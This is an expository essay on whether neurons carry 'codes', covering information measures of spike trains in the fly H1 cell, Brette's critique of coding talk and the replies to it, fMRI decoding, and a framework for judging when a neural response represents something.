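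Zheng and Meister answer a version of this objection with the example of kittens that grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical. The range of angles had shrunk from 180 degrees to 40, so they credit the kittens with learning log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. That is the reduction in uncertainty about the angle of each new stripe. Recording the center and width of the new range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits. Both amounts are tiny, but the example covers only one simple statistic of what a kitten sees and leaves out other things it learns, such as how to pounce.

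Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he finds communicating through his fingers too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and could just as well use a telephone. For dictating sentences, that follows if the limit lies in choosing what to say. For an implant that moved a paralyzed person's legs, the rate needed would depend on how much the user had to control. A few bits a second might be enough if the user only chose where to go and a computer kept the legs balanced. If the user's brain had to make every correction, the implant would have to carry those bits as well.

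## The dispute over neural codes

Zheng and Meister's estimate of what the senses take in starts from the information a single cell can transmit. Neuroscientists have measured this information in bits for decades, and many of them say that a cell "encodes" a color, a sound or a movement. A code in the strict sense, such as Morse, lets a receiver recover the message. But a neuroscientist who writes that a cell encodes movement may mean only that the cell fires more when something moves. The dispute over neural codes is about when a response like this is evidence of a code in the strict sense.

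### What is a sensory relay for?

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) thought that physiologists had plenty of facts about sensory relays, where one set of nerve cells passes signals to the next, but no short statement of what a relay does. He thought they were much like an anatomist who could describe a wing's feathers, muscles and lightness without knowing that wings are for flying.

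Barlow himself proposed that sensory relays recode messages to remove redundancy, an idea neuroscientists now call efficient coding. Telegraph companies did something similar when they replaced standard greetings with numbers. Neighboring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so signaling each point separately would be redundant. Removing that redundancy would help fit the signals into the human optic nerve, which has only about one fiber for every six cones in the eye.

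The proposal makes predictions about single cells. A cell's response can vary only within a limited range, and noise makes similar response levels hard to tell apart. According to *Information Maximization in Single Neurons*, if the noise is the same at every level, the most efficient cell uses every level equally often, which maximizes the entropy of its responses.

Suppose a cell has four distinguishable responses and the scenery contains eight degrees of contrast, from 1 (much darker than the surroundings) to 8 (much brighter). Moderate contrasts are common and extreme ones rare, with probabilities of 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The cell could divide the range evenly or match its responses to the scenery:

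| Response | Even division | Matched division |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Contrasts 1–2 (probability 1/8) | Contrasts 1–3 (1/4) |
| Second | Contrasts 3–4 (3/8) | Contrast 4 (1/4) |
| Third | Contrasts 5–6 (3/8) | Contrast 5 (1/4) |
| Highest | Contrasts 7–8 (1/8) | Contrasts 6–8 (1/4) |

The even division transmits 1.81 bits per contrast and the matched division transmits 2, the most that four responses can carry.

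Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this on flies. He first measured the contrasts in lakeside vegetation. He then changed the contrast in front of a fly's eye and recorded the voltage of cells that receive signals directly from its light detectors. The cells' response curve was close to the cumulative distribution of the natural contrasts, so a contrast higher than 75% of those by the lake produced a response about 75% of the way up the cell's range. Each quarter of the range represents about a quarter of the contrasts, as in the matched division.

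Laughlin measured the scenery and the cells separately, so their agreement is good evidence that something in evolution or development fitted the cells to the scenery. He could also predict the curve without knowing what a fly uses contrast for. But the prediction treats every contrast as equally worth distinguishing, and the matched cell in the table can't distinguish contrast 8 from contrast 6. If contrast 8 were the glint of a wasp, a different curve would be better under a distance function that penalized missing it.

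In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow later concluded that he had overemphasized compression and saving neurons in his original hypothesis, but had been right to draw attention to redundancy. An animal has to act on what is probably out there, and the regularities in its sensory messages are its evidence for that.

### Seventy-eight bits a second

Laughlin's cells respond with graded voltages, but most neurons that signal over a distance use spikes. A given cell's spikes are practically identical, so any information they carry has to be in their timing. In the 1990s a group at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton worked out how to measure that information without first guessing which patterns of spikes matter.

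Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, recorded from H1, a cell in the fly's visual system that fires more when the scene moves horizontally inward and less when it moves outward. The immobilized fly faced a screen on which vertical stripes jittered left and right at random. The researchers divided the recording into 3-millisecond bins and wrote 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one, so that 30 milliseconds of recording became a ten-digit "word" such as 0001000010. They counted how often each word occurred and applied Shannon's formula, which gave an entropy of 157 bits a second.

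Some of that entropy is noise. To find out how much, the researchers played the same sequence of movements many times and compared the words that began at the same moment in each showing. A perfectly reliable cell would have produced the same word every time, but H1's words varied, and the entropy of this variation averaged about 79 bits a second. Subtracting it from the total leaves 78 bits a second, or 1.8 bits per spike, of information about the movement. The mutual information on the armies' noisy line was calculated by the same subtraction.

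The main difficulty is collecting enough data. A stretch of 100 milliseconds could produce some 200,000 different words, and sampling them properly would take far more than three hours of recording. With too little data, rare words don't appear and the entropy estimate is too low. To check their estimates, Strong and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the entropy from how often two randomly chosen stretches were identical. This limit is the Rényi entropy with α = 2, which never exceeds the Shannon entropy. At around 100 milliseconds, the direct estimate fell below the limit and was therefore unreliable, so they extrapolated from shorter words.

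They also repeated the analysis with bins ranging from 800 milliseconds down to 2. Wide bins essentially count spikes, while narrow ones record when each spike occurred. As the bins narrowed, the information rose to 90 bits a second, staying at roughly half of the total entropy at every bin width. A researcher who only counts spikes over long periods will miss most of the information about movement in H1's firing. In a 1996 preprint, Strong and colleagues mention recordings from the frog's auditory system in which information reached 90% of the total entropy for sounds with the spectrum of natural frog calls.

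The method needs no assumption about what the spikes stand for, so it doesn't identify what they stand for. To connect the spikes with particular movements, researchers have to decode them. In experiments from 1991, a team including William Bialek, one of the NEC group, reconstructed the changing speed of the pattern from H1's spikes, using a decoding procedure they had calibrated on speeds they already knew.

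### A fly in the woods

The number of bits also depends on which movements the fly sees. *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997), by Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and other members of the group, compared steady motion with motion that kept changing, as it does in nature. Changing motion produced much more reproducible spikes, which carried more than twice the information one would expect from the irregular firing that steady motion produced.

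Two other fly researchers, Anne-Kathrin Warzecha and Martin Egelhaaf, disagreed. In *Variability in spike trains during constant and dynamic stimulation* (1999), they reported recordings from the same cell in which the variability was much the same for constant and changing motion over large parts of its range. They showed the fly movements that another fly, tethered in a flight simulator, had generated by steering. They held that the timing of individual spikes did not matter for these movements, and that the useful signal was an average over 40 to 100 milliseconds.

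de Ruyter van Steveninck, Borst and Bialek, in *Real time encoding of motion*, replied that the simulator's movements were too tame. They never exceeded 100 degrees a second, while the heads of flies in nearly free flight easily pass 1,000 and can reach well over 3,000. So the researchers fixed a wild fly in a plastic tube with wax, mounted it on a motor with the recording equipment, and took it to a sunny wood near where they had caught it. There they rotated it along the path of a real aerial chase between two flies, at half speed for technical reasons, and played the five-second sequence 200 times. They found H1 to be even more precise than in the laboratory.

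The outdoor experiment is the better guide to flies in nature, because its set of messages is closer to what a flying fly sees. But the fly in the wood, like the flies in the laboratory, had no influence over the movements it saw.

### The color-blind cone

Romain Brette, who rejects engineering concepts in brain theory generally, makes his most detailed case against neural codes in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette 2018), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed in 2019 with 27 commentaries. He finds three ideas in the word "code": correspondence (the signal varies with something in the world), representation (the signal stands for that thing to a reader) and causation (the signal causes what happens next). Experiments like those on H1 establish correspondence, but a theory in which the brain reads its codes and acts on them needs all three.

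The heart's pacemaker cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so an experimenter could estimate running speed from their firing. But few people would say that the heart encodes running speed.

Brette also argues that the correspondence is usually weaker than it looks. If an experimenter shines lights of different wavelengths but equal intensity on a single cone, the cone's electric current varies with the wavelength, and the experimenter may report that the cone "encodes" wavelength. But the current also varies with intensity, so a bright light at a wavelength the cone absorbs poorly can produce the same current as a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well. This is why an animal with only one type of cone is color-blind. The experimenter could work out the wavelength only because the intensity was fixed.

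Two coins make this exact. Let *s* be the result of one fair coin and *n* the result of another, each 0 or 1. Let *r* be 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match:

| *s* | *n* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Whether *r* is 0 or 1, *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *r* provides no information about *s*, and *I*(*s*;*r*) = 0. But for someone who already knows *n*, *r* determines *s*, so the mutual information given *n* is 1 bit.

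An experimenter who keeps *n* fixed will find a perfect correspondence between *s* and *r*, and could report it as a code. The result would be correct, but a cell that receives only *r* could not use the correspondence when *n* varies. The arrangement is a cipher in which *s* is the message, *r* is the encrypted text, and *n* is the key, which the experimenter knows from having chosen it.

A real cone loses less than this. Suppose a light is equally likely to be bright or dim, and equally likely to have a wavelength that the cone absorbs well or badly. Bright light that it absorbs well gives a strong current, dim light that it absorbs badly gives a weak one, and the other two combinations give the same medium current. The current provides half a bit about the wavelength on average, compared with one bit when the intensity is known. A second cone with the opposite sensitivities restores the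 full bit, because each of the four combinations produces a different pair of currents. Animals with color vision compare the responses of different types of cones in this way.

Brette's other main example comes from hearing. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right, and some neurons in the auditory system fire most for a particular delay. If an experimenter plays one sound repeatedly and changes only the delay, the number of spikes varies with the delay. But the number also depends on features such as the sound's loudness and mix of frequencies, so outside the laboratory many combinations of sound and direction can produce the same count. The delay doesn't correspond to a single direction either, because it varies with the sound's frequencies even when the source stays in one place. Animals can still locate sounds. After hearing a click that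 lasts a tenth of a millisecond, for example, a cat can turn its eyes toward the source.

A group of neurons can resolve an ambiguity that a single neuron can't, as the second cone does, so the cone argument counts more against claims about single cells than against codes in general. Brette thinks groups face the same difficulty, because a pattern across a thousand cells also has to be matched with things in the world, and the match can change with circumstances.

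For example, the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex depend on the task an animal is doing. The neuroscientists Charles Gilbert and Wu Li have suggested that this causes no confusion because the areas that receive the cells' signals also sent the instruction to change. In the coin example, this would mean that the receiver had set *n* itself and so had the key. In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) asks what would happen if several areas sent conflicting instructions.

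Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. Many sensory neurons gradually fire less when a stimulus stays constant, and researchers often describe this as a way of transmitting more information. Brette argues that adaptation does this only for a receiver that knows how the responses have changed, which an experimenter can look up but an animal cannot. He wants evidence that later stages of the brain compensate for the change, which is a reasonable demand that experiments could meet.

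### Who holds the codebook?

Even a perfect correspondence would not settle Brette's second idea, representation. He holds that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. The NEC group could relate H1's spikes to movement because they could see both the spikes and the screen, but the fly has no separate view of the screen to check its spikes against. If another group of cells held the codebook, those cells would already need to represent the movement, the spikes and the relation between them, which is the ability the code was supposed to explain.

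Gallistel (2019), in *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations*, thinks Shannon's theory already contains the answer. Communication requires a set of possible messages, and the structure of the receiving brain determines what those messages are, so the brain does not have to be given a list of them. In color vision, for example, an eye with three types of cone can register differences between lights that an eye with two types cannot.

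Gallistel, a psychologist who studies animal learning, adds that many of these messages are quantities, such as distances, directions and durations. His example is an animal that uses the sun to fly to food, as bees and other insects do. Suppose the food is at a compass direction of 120 degrees and the sun is at 150 degrees. The animal should fly 30 degrees to the left of the sun. If the sun has moved to 180 degrees two hours later, it should fly 60 degrees to the left. To get the angle right at any hour, Gallistel argues, the brain must subtract the sun's direction from the food's. It therefore has to encode both directions, and nobody can study how neurons process such numbers without first asking how they encode them.

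Brette answers that the evidence is entirely about behavior. It shows that the insect acts *as if* it were subtracting one angle from another, which is compatible with many mechanisms. He draws a warning from research on hearing. High-pitched sounds are louder in the nearer ear, and people and many other mammals use the difference to locate them. Theorists inferred that some neurons must subtract one loudness from the other, and for decades physiologists had recordings that seemed to come from such neurons in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem. In 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues reported that earlier researchers had mostly been recording from the wrong cells. The principal cells, which send signals on to other areas, fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

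The story is a good reason to distrust a recording that fits a theory too neatly, but it is less effective against Gallistel's argument about the sun. A sailor could get the same angle without arithmetic by turning one cardboard disc on top of another, but would get lost unless the position of one disc varied with the direction of the sun and the position of the other with the direction of the destination. Likewise, something in the insect has to vary with the direction of the sun and something with the direction of the food, and the two must together affect its course. Behavior alone can establish this, but it can't establish that the firing rate of any neuron plays either part, or that the insect has anything resembling numbers.

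The objection about the codebook can also be answered, because a receiver can respond correctly to a signal without knowing what it means, as the ocean bacteria do with their magnets. Natural selection fitted their response to the signal, and learning could do the same within an animal's lifetime. Some commentators therefore proposed asking what the brain can decode from its neurons, rather than what an experimenter can. Brette objects that a decoder turns signals back into the original kind of message, whereas the brain doesn't turn its spikes back into light. But a receiver can make full use of a message without reconstructing it, as a garrison does when it marches when it should.

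Cao and Rathkopf (2019), in *Modest and immodest neural codes*, think that Brette's arguments work against "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, but not against "modest" codes, which neurons themselves may learn. For example, a neuron might adjust its connections until it responds differently to two patterns of spikes from its neighbors. It would have learned to tell the patterns apart without any access to the sounds or sights that caused them. An experimenter who knows about those causes might describe one pattern as "a click from the left", but nothing in the neuron would correspond to that description. Cao and Rathkopf accept that modest codes will probably explain only a modest amount.

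### Gears and parking spaces

Brette's third objection concerns causes. A telegram travels in one direction, but neurons affect the neurons that affect them, and an animal's movements change what its senses receive next. Neurons also affect other cells through single spikes at particular times, whereas a firing rate is an average that an experimenter calculates.

In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend the ordinary scientific practice of dividing a system into parts and asking what each part does. Biologists say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even though both serve the goals of the whole animal. Psychologists can likewise divide an ability into simpler and simpler steps, until the simplest need no psychological description. Encoding and decoding are useful steps because one can define them by probabilities alone. Barack and Jaegle also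 argue that one-way steps are compatible with circular systems. Each link in a loop can run one way, and engineers routinely approximate continuous systems well by calculating them in small steps.

Brette responds with the example of three gears arranged in a triangle, each touching the other two. Any two of the gears could turn without the third, but all three together are locked. An investigator who studied them only in pairs would conclude that the mechanism works.

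He also describes an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. The boss, who comes in early, always finds a space and advises the others to get up earlier. Any one employee who takes this advice will find a space, so an experiment would confirm that arriving early causes success. But if everyone takes it, two people will still have nowhere to park. Brette's warning applies to experiments in which a researcher changes one neuron's activity and observes a change in behavior. The result may be genuine and still give the wrong idea of how the system works.

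Both examples are fair warnings, but the gears also illustrate what Barack and Jaegle are defending. Two touching gears turn in opposite directions. If the first gear in the triangle turns clockwise, the second must turn counterclockwise and the third clockwise. But the third also touches the first, so it would have to turn counterclockwise too. Anyone can work out that the gears will jam from the rule about pairs and a drawing of how they fit together. The explanation requires both what the parts do to each other and how they are arranged.

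H1 supports Brette's argument better than the gears do. When a free fly turns, the scene moves across its eyes, H1's firing changes, and the fly corrects its flight, which moves the scene again. H1 thus helps to cause the movements it will respond to next. In the laboratory, a computer determined the movements beforehand, so the 78 bits a second were measured in a fly that couldn't steer. A researcher could calculate the mutual information between movement and spikes in free flight too, but mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would combine the effect of the movement on the spikes with the effect of the spikes on the movement. Following Barack and Jaegle, the researcher could divide the loop into short one-way steps and measure or interfere with each separately.

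Brette believes that the idea of neural coding encourages a "bureaucratic model of the brain", in which officials read forms, fill in new ones and pass them along. Unlike an official handling forms, a fly has to respond quickly, and an information rate doesn't measure whether spikes arrive in time. If all of H1's spikes arrived a second late, they would still provide 78 bits a second about the movement on the screen. But a fly's behavioral response time is about 30 milliseconds, and a correction delayed by a second would come too late to keep it from hitting a wall.

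Brette prefers to explain simple reflexes without mentioning codes. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. The way the neurons and the muscle act on one another explains why the muscle returns to a stable length, without a code for length or a neuron that subtracts. This explanation works, and it may be enough for some reflexes. But it assumes that the sensory neuron fires more when the muscle is longer. If the neuron fired at random, the muscle would not settle, so the natural information in the neuron's firing is part of the explanation whether or not anyone calls it a code.

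### Light, sound and trees

Brette accepts some uses of the word "code". In his response, he grants that converting light or sound into electrical signals can be a problem of communication, and that it is reasonable to ask about noise and redundancy there. The optic nerve may also qualify, because it is a bottleneck through which signals travel mostly in one direction. His criticism therefore doesn't undermine Laughlin's result. He adds only that efficiency can't be the full explanation, since species in the same surroundings can have different kinds of color vision, and that Barlow himself recognized other views of the retina, such as a detector of particular things that the animal reacts to.

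His doubts begin with perception and thought. He asks whether a category such as "tree" exists in the world, ready to be sent to the brain, or whether minds construct it. His example is one of his son's picture books, in which animals find a potty. The frog takes it for a bathtub, the dog for a bowl and the mouse for a slide. The same light reaches all three, but each animal perceives what it could do with the object, much as Gibson would have expected.

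Gallistel could accept the story, since he also thinks that the structure of an animal's brain determines its set of possible messages, but he still describes perception as "world-brain communication." Brette replies that cognition is not this kind of communication, because the animal has to build its knowledge of the world from the relations between its actions and what it senses. One could calculate the mutual information between the potty and the frog's behavior on either view, so the calculation wouldn't show which is right.

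Reeke (2019), in *Not just a bad metaphor*, goes further than Brette. He argues that codes imply algorithms, which compute outputs without reference to what the signals mean, and that brains contain no algorithms, only operations on meaningful signals. But an operation can respond appropriately to what a signal means without referring to that meaning. A thermostat's metal strip starts the furnace at the right time because a designer chose and installed it for that purpose. Neurons also respond to the physical effects of the spikes they receive, regardless of what the spikes mean, so Reeke's "meaningful signals" must get their meaning from how the parts came to fit together.

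Some commentators accused Brette of rejecting representations, and others criticized him for keeping them. He thinks animals act on things that are absent or still to come, like the cat that turns toward a click after it has ended, and he is willing to call this representation. He denies that the representation is a firing rate to be read out, and would look for it in processes that prepare the animal for what may happen next. He admits that this alternative raises more questions than it answers. Coding theorists already have a method that yields numbers, though his objection to reading too much into them is sound. For example, a recording and a list of stimuli can't show whether the fly steers by the millisecond timing that Strong and colleagues measured in H1. Someone would have to disturb the timing and see whether the fly's steering changes.

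## When the brain uses the information in a signal

As with H1's spikes, researchers can extract information from scans of human brains without knowing whether the brain acts on it. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Kamitani and Tong could tell from such scans which way a pattern in front of a person was tilted. A typical voxel in the primary visual cortex contains some 40,000 neurons, which between them respond to every tilt, but some voxels respond slightly more to one tilt than to others. A computer program could identify the tilt by combining these slight biases across the whole area.

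As de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) point out in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, the receiver in such an experiment is the experimenter. That is enough for a doctor scanning an unresponsive patient for signs of consciousness. But to explain vision, researchers need to know what other parts of the brain can receive. Each cell in V2, the next visual area, gets signals from only a small region of the primary visual cortex, so none of them could combine biases from the whole area as the program did. Some other part of the brain might be able to, but researchers would have to show that it does.

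A brain-damaged patient known as DF is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to one another, although researchers could work this out from scans of DF's brain. In the primary visual cortex, neighboring cells respond to neighboring points in the field of view, which makes the area a kind of map, and researchers can reconstruct DF's map from the scans. The case shows that an intact map isn't enough for the judgment. Healthy brains could still use the map, since DF's injury may have destroyed whatever normally receives information from it.

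Decoding can also miss information that is there. In one area that Dubois and colleagues studied, individual neurons fired at different rates for different faces, but a program working from MRI scans couldn't tell the faces apart, probably because cells with different preferences were evenly mixed within each voxel.

One way to look for evidence that the brain uses the information in a signal is to compare a decoding program's mistakes with the person's. Williams and colleagues used a program to decode which of three kinds of shape a person was looking at from activity in several brain areas. When people misidentified a shape, the program often made the same mistake if it was decoding the lateral occipital cortex. Its errors from earlier visual areas were unrelated to people's answers. This suggests that people's answers depended on lateral occipital activity, but the match is only a correlation,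 and another area could have caused both that activity and the answers.

de-Wit and colleagues go as far as to hold that a signal no receiver uses is not information at all. They compare two heaters, each connected by a wire to a temperature gauge. One runs for as long as current flows. The other switches on or off whenever a pulse arrives. An engineer who measured only the current couldn't say whether the room was getting warmer. This is a good argument for studying the receiver, but the definition is too strict, since it implies that tree rings carry no information until someone counts them. It is clearer to say that a signal can carry information that the brain doesn't use.

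### Ripe apples

Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (*Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, 2026), sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer when they claim that a neural response represents something. In their main example, researchers show a volunteer apples, record a response in the volunteer's brain, and note which apples the volunteer decides to eat. The researchers suspect that the response, *r*, represents ripeness, *s*. Other features of the apples, such as color, are *n*. The evidence can concern four things:

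- *Sensitivity*, *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*), is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- *Specificity*, *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*), is the share of the response's own variability that ripeness accounts for.
- *Invariance*, 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*)/*H*(*r*|*s*), concerns the variability that remains in the response among apples of the same ripeness. It is the share of this variability that color does *not* account for.
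- *Functionality* is whether later processes, such as the decision to eat, get their information about ripeness from this response. It has no formula, because it is a matter of cause and effect.

The three formulas give values from 0 to 1. Sensitivity and specificity can differ because they divide the same mutual information by different entropies. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and a response has eight equally common levels that show whether an apple is ripe but otherwise vary with its size. The response provides the full one bit about ripeness, so its sensitivity is 1, but its entropy is three bits, so its specificity is only 1/3. Now suppose there are four equally common degrees of ripeness, and a response with two levels separates the riper two from the others. Its sensitivity is 1/2 and its specificity is 1. The H1 cell had a specificity of about one half, since 78 of the 157 bits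 a second in its spikes were about the movement on the screen.

Suppose now that the volunteer has one cell that responds to ripeness and another that responds to color, each with 10% errors. The researchers start with a variety of apple in which the ripe ones are always red and the unripe ones always green. They then switch to a variety in which color and ripeness vary independently. Half the apples are ripe and half are red in both cases, and the formulas give these results:

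| Apples | Cell | Sensitivity to ripeness | Specificity to ripeness | Invariance to color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color matches ripeness | Responds to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Color matches ripeness | Responds to color | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Color varies independently | Responds to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Color varies independently | Responds to color | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

With the first variety, the researchers cannot tell the two cells apart. Even the perfect score for invariance doesn't help, because all the ripe apples are the same color, so the score can't show whether color affects the response. More recordings would not help either. The researchers need ripe green apples, and they will look for them only if they have thought of color as a possible explanation. If the response depended on smell, both varieties might mislead them.

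The last figure in the table shows a limitation of the invariance formula. The color cell scores 0.47 for invariance to color, although color is the only feature it responds to, because its errors count as variability that color doesn't explain. A cell that fired at random would have an invariance of 1 to every feature. Invariance is therefore worth reporting only for a response that is also sensitive to something.

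The framework also explains what later stages of the brain can achieve. By the data processing inequality, no area can carry more information about the kind of object in view than the earlier stages that supply all its information about the object. According to Pohl and colleagues, sophisticated programs can already decode the kind of object from early visual areas. In the inferotemporal cortex, a later area, responses are more specific to the kind of object and depend less on viewing angle. The later processing makes the information easier to separate from everything else without adding to it.

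### Moving the needle

Many brain responses vary with ripeness and predict whether the volunteer will eat, but don't affect the decision. For example, activity might spread from the area that drives the decision to a neighboring one. Recording alone can't completely rule this out, so the best evidence that the brain uses the information in a response comes from changing the response while keeping the stimulus the same.

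In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area, or MT, of monkeys that had to report which way a display was moving. Each MT neuron fires most for motion in a particular direction, and stimulating neurons tuned to one direction shifted the monkeys' reports toward it. In other experiments, chemical damage to MT specifically impaired monkeys' perception of motion, and magnetic stimulation that suppressed the corresponding area in people had a similar effect.

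As de-Wit and colleagues note, a lesion disrupts every code an area could be using, whether the code relies on firing rates, timing or patterns across many cells. It therefore shows that the area matters, but not which aspect of its activity does. The shift that stimulation caused in the monkeys' reports is more informative, because the researchers could predict its direction from the stimuli the cells responded to most strongly.

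Research on place cells has addressed all four of the framework's dimensions. Each of these cells in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky found them in 1971, but the psychologist Edward Tolman had proposed in 1948, from watching rats run mazes, that rats rely on "cognitive maps". Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, uses this history to argue that behavior can be evidence for a representation before anyone has recorded from a cell.

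Wilson and McNaughton provided evidence of sensitivity in 1993, when they showed that researchers can tell where an animal is from the combined firing of many place cells. Evidence of invariance comes from experiments in which the cells kept responding to location after particular sights, sounds and smells changed, although the cells do need some visual cues. Pohl and colleagues also take the lack of response to such changes as evidence of specificity. That evidence is weaker, because the firing might still vary for reasons nobody tested. Gothard and colleagues found in 1996 that some of the cells respond to location relative to landmarks or a reward, while others respond to absolute location, so "place" is not quite the same feature for every cell.

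The evidence that the brain uses this information comes from two interventions. In 2020 Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells for locations that an animal associated with a reward or with the start of its run. The animal behaved as if it were at those locations when it was somewhere else. In 2015 de Lavilléon and colleagues stimulated a reward pathway in the brains of sleeping animals whenever a particular place cell fired spontaneously. After waking, the animals headed for the place that the cell responded to.

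The framework's other two main examples are less complete. The evidence that the brain uses activity in the primary visual cortex to judge the tilt of lines is correlational. The firing of single cells there predicts better than chance which tilt a monkey will report, even when the image has no tilt. The evidence of use is stronger for the number of items in a group. When researchers chemically silenced number-sensitive neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex, the animals stopped responding to number. But invariance is in dispute, since in one set of human brain scans, the number that a patch of parietal cortex responded to most depended on the size of the items. The patch may therefore register some mixture of number and size.

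### Do the four tests add up to meaning?

The metal strip in a thermostat does well on all four tests if the feature is whether the room is too cold. Its position indicates whether the room is too cold, little else moves it, and it starts the furnace. Anyone who denies that the strip has semantic content must therefore require more than the four tests. This is consistent with Pohl and colleagues' statement that their framework is "not designed to address philosophical questions about what a representation is".

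The tests don't provide a standard for error. They do allow for inaccuracy. In one of the framework's examples, people who can't tell trees apart often mistake another tree for a beech, yet species may still be the feature to which their response is most sensitive. But under the apple test, apparent mistakes tend to count as correct responses to some other feature. To apply it to the frog that snaps at pellets, researchers would compare flies with pellets of the same size, darkness and speed. If the frog's cell fired equally for both, its sensitivity to food would disappear, just as the color cell's sensitivity to ripeness did. The researchers would then conclude, with Neander, that the cell's response to the pellet was correct. To conclude, with Millikan, that it was an error, they would have to appeal to what the response is for, which none of the formulas measures.

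The supplement to Pohl and colleagues' 2024 preprint comes closer to an account of error. Suppose a person looks at lines tilted by 30 degrees and reports 25. If researchers knew how later areas read the response, they could check whether the response itself stood for 25 degrees, and so misrepresented the tilt, or whether something went wrong afterward. This is a sensible way to locate the mistake, but it works only once the researchers have decided which tilt the response is about. Suppose the person's head was leaning five degrees, so that the lines were at 25 degrees relative to the eye. A response that stood for 25 degrees would then be wrong about the lines and right about the image on the retina. The researchers could settle which tilt the response is about by finding out whether later processes use it as information about the lines or about the retinal image. They could not settle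 this by calculating *I*(*s*;*r*), which does not measure how the response is used.

### Causal mediators

The neuroscientist John Krakauer (not the David Krakauer who answered Epstein) and the philosopher William Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what scientists gain by positing representations. Krakauer and Ramsey think scientists could explain and predict just as much with "causal mediators". Sprevak and Fallon report this argument in *Intro to the Symposium* (2026), a summary of a collection of papers on representation.

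In the MT experiment, for example, motion on the screen changes the firing of certain cells, and their firing changes what the monkey reports. This description is enough to predict that stimulating the cells will shift the report, and in which direction. Adding that the cells *represent* motion yields no further prediction about the experiment.

*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) defends such talk by arguing that it gives neuroscientists a reason to focus on distant causes. When a person sees a face, the light entering the eye and the activity of the retina also cause the brain's response, but researchers describe the response as representing the face. That reason is useful, but the invariance test can provide it too. If the response stays the same when the lighting and angle change, and stops when the face is gone, researchers have good reason to single out the face, even if they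 speak only of causal mediators.

Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which might, for example, depend on how higher-level computations use the state. *What are we talking about?*, an essay Krakauer co-wrote for The Transmitter, describes a similarly demanding sense of "representation", in which a representation has flexible, abstract content, can be active when its original cause is absent, and is in fact used as a representation. The essay contrasts this with the looser habit of calling any correlation a representation, and notes that researchers now find signs of an animal's choices and actions all over the brain, even in early sensory areas.

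Place cells come closer to the demanding sense than MT cells do. When a place cell fires during sleep, the animal is not at the place the cell responds to, so the cell is active without its usual cause. When the animal wakes and heads for that place from somewhere else, it needs something in its brain that relates the place to its present position. A critic can still describe every step as one event causing another, but the description would have to include states that vary with the location of a place where the animal is not, and that steer the animal toward it, which is much of what people mean by a map in the brain.

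### Reluctance to say "misrepresents"

Pohl and colleagues believe that neuroscientists implicitly agree on what characterizes representation. A survey by the philosophers Favela and Machery (2023), *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gives some reason to doubt this. They analyzed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. The overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations.

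The participants also read short accounts of invented experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, mainly of faces. They rated on a seven-point scale whether they would say that the brain activity "represents" the pictures, "is about" them, "identifies" them, "responds to" them, "processes" them or "carries information" about them. The scientists accepted the last three descriptions but on average neither agreed nor disagreed with the first three. Their answers for "represents" clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

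Favela and Machery varied the details of their scenarios to find out what affects scientists' use of "represents". Whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area made little difference. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces and not also to houses, but the effect for neuroscientists was too small to be statistically reliable. Telling participants that the area belonged to a wider network for recognizing faces made no detectable difference. In the final scenario, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, and both groups were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept is unclear and may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which can't be wrong.

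In a commentary under the same title, Richmond (2023) objects that the study's design doesn't suit its goal and that its conclusion assumes an implausible view of scientific concepts. The objection has some merit, since a doctor who can't diagnose flu from three sentences about a patient may still know what flu is. In a discussion of Favela and Machery's *Precis* of the survey, Machery granted that the data can't rule out that participants avoided "misrepresents" because they wanted more evidence. He added that a well-known face area does not seem to be doing what it should when it responds to a house.

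The finding about the wider network appears to contradict Pohl and colleagues, who treat use by the rest of the brain as one mark of a representation. But the scenario described the area only as part of a network and included no result like the shift in the monkeys' reports. Scientists' actions may also be better evidence than their ratings of sentences, and the researchers who stimulated place cells went to considerable trouble to find out whether the brain uses those cells.

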